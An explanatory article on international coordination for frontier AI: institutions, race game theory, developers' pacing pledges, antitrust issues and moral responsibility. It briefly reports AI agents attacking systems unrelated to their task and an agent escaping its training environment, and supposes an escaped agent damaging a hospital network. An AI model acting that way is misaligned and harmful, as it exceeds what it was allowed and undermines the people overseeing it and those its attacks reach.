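# Global coordination on advanced AI: institutions, measures and responsibility

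## What has to be coordinated, and among whom

Global coordination on advanced AI is the effort to get the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments with power over them, to act on shared expectations about safety. It covers scientific assessment of the risks, common rules, checks on whether the parties follow them, and ways to spread the benefits. The leading companies work mostly in the United States and China, but most of the people their products could harm live elsewhere. Proposals for coordination borrow heavily from older arrangements for nuclear energy, civil aviation and climate science, and much of the debate is about how closely AI resembles those cases.

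### Frontier models and how developers make them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The frontier has no fixed numerical definition. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese-led group with foreign members, defines frontier models by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power, on the ground that the boundary keeps moving. This is reasonable as a description but less useful to someone drafting a rule, who has to state which models the rule covers on the day it takes effect.

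A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts in response to examples; no programmer writes them by hand. Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, often with images and sound as well, and the computer adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence produced by this simple process. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The second stage, post-training, mainly uses reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, rewards outputs that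 people prefer or that a program can verify (such as a correct sum or code that runs), and penalises the others.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. By early 2026 the compute, data and specialised labour for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps keep the number of frontier developers small. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also use extra compute on every question after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this extra compute and to post-training. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

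An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Agents can write software, so they can do some AI research, much of which consists of writing software and running experiments with it. If they took over enough of that research, each generation of models could speed up the development of the next, and negotiators would have less time than the founders of any earlier regime had.

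Some AI progress has already sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting unseen text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The result may not hold across the field, because all the models are OpenAI's and were tested on its own code.

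### Why one country's rules do not contain the risk

Suppose a developer in California releases a model with a gap in its safeguards against cyberattacks. A criminal in a second country uses the model to break into the network of a hospital in a third. The hospital's patients never used the product, own no shares in the company and cannot vote for the legislators who oversee it. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality.

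*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for international governance on the grounds that a state may fail to manage AI risks within its own territory, however good its rules are, because people can reach AI products from abroad and the effects of misuse and accidents cross borders. The risks it describes are dangerous chemistry and biology, cyberweapons, disinformation, and accidents with AI systems that control something important. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the developers that such governance would bind.

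Evidence for these dangers is uneven, and cyberattacks are the best documented. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software, and criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference judged that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems had already done tangible harm to a considerable extent. It also said that catastrophic risks, such as losing control of a highly autonomous system, could have far-reaching consequences, but that nobody yet understands well what would trigger them.

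Developers other than the field's leaders can also cause problems. Some publish their models' weights and cannot recall them afterwards. Others train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. This technique, called distillation, cannot advance the frontier, but it spreads capabilities that are just behind it. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. An agreement among today's leaders would therefore gain time, but its members would have to decide what to do about everyone who catches up.

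The case for international coordination on AI is strongest where the harm crosses a border and is hard to undo. Much AI policy needs no international agreement. If a bank in Brazil uses a biased model to reject Brazilian borrowers, for example, Brazilian courts and regulators can deal with the bank.

### The parties whose agreement would count

The frontier developers come first, because they decide what to train and when to release it. The leading companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Each has reason to fear falling behind if it holds back alone. The American and Chinese governments can each bind the companies on their own soil, which no foreign body can do without that government's consent.

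Chip makers hold a different kind of power, because training frontier models takes very large numbers of advanced processors. A few countries host most of the chip supply chain and the cloud computing industry. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used that position to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States went further and set licence requirements for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American-designed chips there remotely. These restrictions involve Nvidia, the American company whose chips are most at issue, regardless of its own wishes.

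Nearly all states have no frontier developer. They bear the risk but have little direct control over its source, although some of them host the machines, as the new licence rule shows. Many would also struggle to act on a warning. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The Conference warns against reading the sample as a ranking, and its assessment covers published arrangements, which may work better or worse in practice.

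As of December 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are talking, but nothing they have announced would constrain any developer. At a summit in Washington in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, while the Chinese text says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also promised to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" it. A day later his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and China's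 president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Among the developers, OpenAI has published its pretraining figures and called for a shared basis for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work and oversight can keep up.

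### Coordination, national regulation and world government

Coordination means that parties agree to adjust their conduct to one another's while each keeps its own authority. National regulation needs no such agreement because a state commands everyone in its jurisdiction. A world government would command everyone, including those who had never consented.

These categories overlap in practice. A company that sells in Europe may apply European rules to its product everywhere because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, and it extends European regulation to other countries without their agreement. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinate their chip controls with one another but impose them on China. Two rival developers that adopt the same safety test are coordinating without any government's involvement.

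International inspectors do not amount to a world government, so long as they enter by treaty and a state may decline to sign. A few proposals would go that far. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, quotes one for a UN-backed control agency that would be, in the proposal's words, "functionally equivalent to a world government" for the purpose of containing AI. Most of the proposals leave states to make and enforce the law, and add a body that advises them, sets standards for them or checks that they keep their commitments.

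### Two classifications and four jobs

Ho and colleagues began with eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states carry them out, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped the functions into four model institutions.

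A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance with them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced systems and extend access to people the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them the compute and model access they need, though it might draw safety staff away from the companies doing the dangerous work.

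Maas and Villalobos cut the field more finely, into seven models:

1. scientific consensus-building
2. political consensus-building and norm-setting
3. coordination of policy and regulation
4. enforcement of standards or restrictions
5. stabilisation and emergency response
6. international joint research
7. distribution of benefits or access

The two lists overlap enough to reduce to four jobs.

| Job | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | An older body with a similar job | Chief difficulty |
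|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Model 1 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled research; political pressure on experts |
| Agreeing on rules | Advanced AI Governance Organization, as standard-setter | Models 2 and 3 | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards take years, models months |
| Checking compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization, as monitor | Model 4 | International Atomic Energy Agency | States fear hidden cheating and the loss of secrets |
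| Sharing benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Model 7 | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Dangerous uses spread along with useful ones |

The table splits Ho and colleagues' governance organisation in two because agreeing to a standard demands much less of a state than letting foreigners into a data centre. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. Their scale runs from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, through audits of national regulators to inspections of large computing facilities. A United Nations panel has taken up the first job in the table, while a draft treaty on superintelligence mostly concerns the second and third.

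Two of the seven models, joint research and emergency response, fit the scheme badly. Joint research belongs with assessment when it produces knowledge about risk, and with benefits when it produces a system that others may use. Emergency response belongs to both of the middle two jobs, because it needs a rule about who warns whom and a way to detect incidents. The incident channel between the United States and China is the closest thing to an emergency response system so far.

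### The case for national rules and competition

Many people doubt that AI needs new international laws or institutions. Much existing international law applies to any technology, and states can adapt the bodies they already have. New bodies are slow to gain power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, dates from 1957, but took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only from 1968 and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. Competition also discourages some harms without regulation, since a developer whose product damages its customers' systems will lose those customers to a rival. Howard, a critic whom Maas and Villalobos cite, argues that central control would entrench the leading companies, favour malicious actors willing to steal models, and leave societies less free.

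Slowing AI development could also delay better medicines and higher productivity, and each year of delay would hurt the people who stood to gain from them. Many of those people live in countries with no frontier developer and would have as little say over a slowdown as over an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice governments face here an "evidence dilemma": early action may prove useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

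The argument from competition is the weakest of these. Customers punish a developer for harming them, but they have far less reason to punish it for harming a hospital on another continent. The argument from national rules is stronger, because any international agreement would have to work through them. A large market's rules also reach abroad, but only to developers who want to sell there. A European regulator can fine a company with European customers, but it can do very little about weights that someone has already downloaded in a country with no such rules.

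The objection that coordination causes delay is serious, but it applies much more to some of the four jobs than to others. A limit on what developers may train could delay a great deal of research, while a scientific panel or an incident channel delays none. Those who propose such a limit should therefore offer correspondingly stronger evidence that the danger is real and that the limit would reduce it.

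## Why developers keep racing when many say they would rather slow down

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Three days later its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A company can sincerely want the whole field to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, describes two versions of this problem, and a measure that resolves one can fail completely in the other.

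### The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Own choice | Other slows | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

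When racing alone yields 3, the developers are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to slow if it expects the other to slow, and to race otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the other slows. Slowing then yields 4*p* on average, while racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, which happens when *p* is above two thirds. If a developer puts the chance at 60%, racing yields 2.6 on average and slowing yields 2.4, so it will race even though it would prefer that both slowed. Its rival may well be reasoning the same way.

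If the payoff of racing alone rises to 5, racing yields an expected 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other developer slows down. This is more than the 4*p* expected from slowing down, for any *p*. The situation is now a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, though both would have got 4 by slowing down.

In the assurance game, the only obstacle is that the developers don't trust each other to slow down. If one slows first and the other can see it, the other gets 4 by slowing too and 3 by racing, so it slows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that slows first gets nothing because its rival races to get 5, so someone has to change the payoffs. A fine of less than 1 on any developer that races doesn't change what they choose. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, so the developers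 still need to trust each other. With a fine above 2, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Repeated interaction can also help developers hold back. If a developer cheats and its rival responds by racing permanently, the cheater gains 1 once but loses 2 in every later round. This threat works only if the rival detects the cheating soon and the cheater expects later rounds to matter. A developer that thinks it is about to win outright has little reason to fear later losses.

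The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will slow down. Suppose a single racer is enough to spoil the result, and a developer faces four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down. The chance that all four slow down is only about 66%, just short of the two thirds the developer needs to slow down itself.

Both games assume that the developers would rather slow down together than race together, but some may not. The table also leaves out everyone other than the developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) breaks the calculation behind racing into three parts: how heavily a firm discounts the future, how much of the hazard falls on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement among companies can ease the contest, but it does not address harm to outsiders that none of the companies counts.

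### A race in which knowledge can raise the danger

If developers lack confidence in one another, publishing more about their capabilities may not help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason for this doubt, using a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability, *c*, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

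A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A low µ means that skimping on safety improves a team's chances of winning more than skill does.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. With *n* teams, each team has a 1/*n* chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. Two teams with full enmity and µ = 2 therefore take complete precautions, while five such teams set safety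 at 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. Its AI would then succeed with probability *s* − Δ at best, whereas leaving the leader alone is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader sets safety at 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A leader far ahead can take complete precautions, but close races are dangerous enough to raise the average risk.

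Between these extremes, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 0 | 1/2 |
| Their own capability | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Everyone's capability | 5/12 | 2/3 |

In both columns, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but a company that constantly tests its own models does know its own capability. If today's developers published their capabilities, each would go from knowing only its own to knowing everyone's. That would raise the danger from 33% to about 42% when enmity is high and skill matters more than skimping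 on safety, but lower it from 78% to 67% when enmity is moderate and skimping matters more.

The result also depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once, in a race with a single winner. Teams therefore cannot respond when another team cuts corners, or offer to slow down if others do the same. Armstrong and colleagues noted that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, but that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

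### What changes when rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is a stable outcome and a permanent race by both is not. In a middle range, pacing and permanent racing are both stable, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

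That middle range is an assurance game played over time. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That tiny difference is enough to make the leader race. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader earns more by slowing down than by racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide a new model for some time before deploying it can break an understanding and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress.

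The two models disagree about openness because they assume that developers use the information differently. In the older model, the leader uses it to work out how few precautions it can get away with, while in the newer one, firms use it to detect when a rival has sped up. Capability data should therefore help most when it is prompt, covers unreleased models, and comes with an understanding that the companies can hold each other to. Without such an understanding, figures that show a narrow gap between companies could encourage them all to hurry. OpenAI's published pretraining figures do not yet come with such an understanding.

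### What the companies did alone and what they asked of others

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that since about the summer AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He argued that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

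Dario Amodei proposed three steps. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic could do this alone, and it committed to doing so without waiting for others. The second step required companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. The third required democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, said the same day that his company would match the evaluator commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

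*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turns the plan into five principles for legislation that the US Congress would have to pass: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, the law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

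Anthropic also took some steps at once. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), it is also moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician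 who wants development to stop, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) revises the second figure to 85.

OpenAI made its own offer on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people stay in control. They propose that developers agree on limits, measured by perplexity, that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the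 first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Altman and Brockman do say that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell when that promise would apply.

The post also says that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Such competitive losses are hard to judge, because a restriction can slow work on one model without slowing the company much. In August, for example, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments, and the processors allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. The Next Web reports that increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

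### Which game the developers are in

The statements fit an assurance game. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that a cautious developer isn't left behind, which is the outcome with a payoff of 0 in the table. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down, and would say the same things. What developers do is better evidence than what they say, because in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma no developer slows down alone.

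Both companies slowed something alone, and Anthropic at least did not suffer for it immediately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares jumped on the news. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have liked the prospect of regulation or of fewer accidents. Still, if companies find slowing alone less harmful than they feared, they need less assurance that others will slow too. In the assurance game, raising the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1 lowers how sure a developer must be that its rival will slow from 67% to 50%.

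*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar evidence from the laboratory. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had done before, but those who were behind were also more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in an idealised game may behave differently from the board of an AI company, but both findings are what one would expect if developers' restraint depends on what their rivals do and is weakest among those who are behind.

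Among the leading American developers, a slowdown of weeks looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, but a slowdown of years may not. If AI takes over much of AI research, a developer that races alone could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close, and the 3 in the table could become a 5. Rising danger makes racing less attractive, since a disaster would destroy the winner's prize too. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely each developer thinks a disaster is. A developer that considers the risk negligible will keep racing even if all its rivals are ready to stop.

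### Whether a slowdown serves the leaders

A company that is ahead has an interest in everyone slowing down at once. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but observes that when Amodei asked for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which gives the critics some support. Under those terms, the companies that are behind would have to stay behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing, and the two move at the same pace only after the follower has caught up. A leader cannot have both restraint and a permanent lead in that equilibrium, and the experiment suggests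 that trailing rivals would be the first to refuse such terms.

However, the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small competitors. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for more regulators and continued lawsuits. The companies' self-interest is real, but it does not reduce the danger. It is a good reason for people outside the companies to set the limits, and for ensuring that a developer can catch up to a limit without the leading companies' permission.

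### Whether a rival country would follow

The companies in the September discussion are American, and a Chinese developer could use a pause to overtake them. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants tighter export controls to protect the American lead, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

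That answer works for a delay of six weeks, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

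Lifland's plan makes sense if the United States and China are in an assurance game, because a visible first move can then change what the other side expects. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, the United States gives up part of its lead and gains little, though his fallback limits the loss. Export controls make a Chinese breakout less likely, but they also give China reason to think that any agreement would lock it into second place. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. A few months of research could fit within the American lead, but a decade would require China's consent.

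### Agreements among competitors

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to hold back better products can look like a cartel restricting supply. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate the pace of development, and Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one.

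Within days, both remarks appeared in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers alleged in September that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had agreed to slow AI development, in a complaint based on the companies' public statements. Executives can share an opinion without having made an agreement, and the plaintiffs will have to prove that these executives made one. Even a weak case could do some damage, because developers in an assurance game need to tell one another what they intend, and lawyers who have seen a rival's essay used as evidence will advise them to say less.

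Few outside the AI companies support exempting them from antitrust law. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the campaign for it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

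These specialists are probably right about much of what developers need to do together, such as warning one another of attacks or agreeing on how to test a model. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that a bipartisan Senate bill from July would give the sharing of threat information its own narrow exemption. A private agreement about how fast to improve products is much harder to defend, because it restricts what the companies compete on. Legislation would largely avoid this difficulty, because if Congress set the limit, each developer would be obeying the law rather than a bargain with its rivals. Each would also have more reason to expect the others to slow down.

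## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a risk that many produce together

Until a law limits how fast developers may go, everyone involved has an excuse. A researcher can say that the company would hire a replacement, and the company can say that a rival would train the model anyway. Governments can point to developers in other countries, and users can say that one subscription changes nothing. Each excuse may be true. But if each one also removes responsibility, thousands of people could help cause a disaster without anyone having done wrong or having had a duty to prevent it.

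### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Large companies have the same problem. Punishing individuals can be unfair if they could not have prevented the outcome, but blaming only the organisation treats its careful and careless members alike.

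In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that individuals are responsible for more than people usually assume. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Both excuses are narrow. An executive can be at fault without having foreseen the particular mistake, because if staff have strong incentives to finish quickly, the executive should expect some of them to cut corners. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. The head of an AI company who cannot avoid having rivals can still choose how much testing a model gets before release.

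Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed the sum of the individual faults. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such conclusions too hasty. Elsewhere they distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and damages a hospital's network after an engineer misconfigured the test, a manager shortened it and an executive ignored a warning. Perhaps no one is responsible for the whole disaster, but the engineer is responsible for the configuration, the manager for the schedule and the executive for ignoring the warning.

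Blame of this kind is backward-looking responsibility, which concerns what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, and a person can have it without being at fault, as a firefighter does. Persson and Hedlund (2021) point out in *The future of AI in our hands?* that each can lead to the other. Someone who neglects a duty becomes blameworthy, and someone who caused a harm may have a duty to repair it. For the worst AI risks, forward-looking responsibility matters more, since a large enough catastrophe would leave few people to assign blame or collect compensation.

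### Harms with one author and harms that accumulate

How many actors contribute to a risk depends on how the harm comes about. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible collapse. Decisive risk is the chance that an extremely capable system causes a sudden, overwhelming event. In the standard illustration, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse.

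Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk takes place in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals get into homes through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven attack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

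The attackers are to blame for the blackout, but thousands of companies and agencies made society fragile, most of them by doing something small and legal. The developer that built the machine is much more clearly responsible for the paperclip disaster, but its competitors may have contributed too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions when its closest rival is close behind, so a rival that never built a dangerous system could still have helped to cause the disaster.

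One objection to accumulative risk is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic only weakly supports this reply. It showed that a crisis can reach every country quickly, but most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered. The moral question arises even without a permanent collapse, because thousands of small contributions could do lasting damage well short of that, and it would be just as hard to say who was responsible.

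### The argument that humanity cannot be responsible

People often say that humanity is responsible for managing AI. There is a simple argument against this:

1. Only an agent can be responsible for something.
2. A group is an agent only if it has a way of making decisions as a group.
3. Humanity has no such way.

It follows that humanity is not responsible for anything, including AI. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins defends a similar argument about duties. Collins accepts that humanity has abilities, such as the ability to make the Earth uninhabitable, just as a leaderless mob can storm a building when none of its members could do so alone. Describing such abilities helps explain how things happen. But a duty is meant to guide a decision, and only something that can decide can follow it.

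A crowd may appear to decide when all its members decide the same thing, or when they talk one another into it. Collins argues that in both cases each member still has the final say over their own decision, so the group itself has not made one. The same holds when people make conditional commitments, such as "I'll go if you will". If Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to slow down provided the other did, each company would still be making its own decision. A joint board committed to a consistent policy, however, would be a new agent.

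On Collins's account, a group is able to do something only if its members would reliably bring it about by doing their parts. Fifty philosophers throwing darts are not able, as a group, to hit fifty bull's-eyes, even if each can aim at one and they might all get lucky. By this standard, humanity is able to stop training frontier models, because the training would end if every developer stopped. It is much less clear that humanity is able to build a superintelligent system safely, since nobody knows which actions would reliably produce a safe one. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so a duty to hold back is easier to defend than a duty to build a superintelligent system safely.

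### Companies as agents

Unlike humanity, a corporation with suitable procedures can meet the conditions for moral responsibility set out in *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), which draws on List's work with Philip Pettit. It must be an agent, meaning that it has beliefs and goals and acts on them. It must also be able to judge right and wrong and act on those judgments, have access to the relevant information, and control its own choices.

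A company's decision can also differ from the view of everyone who took part in making it. List's example is a court of three judges, but the same could happen on the board of an AI company. Suppose the board will release a model only if the model has passed its tests, its safeguards work and its weights are secure.

| | Passed its tests? | Safeguards work? | Weights secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
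| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

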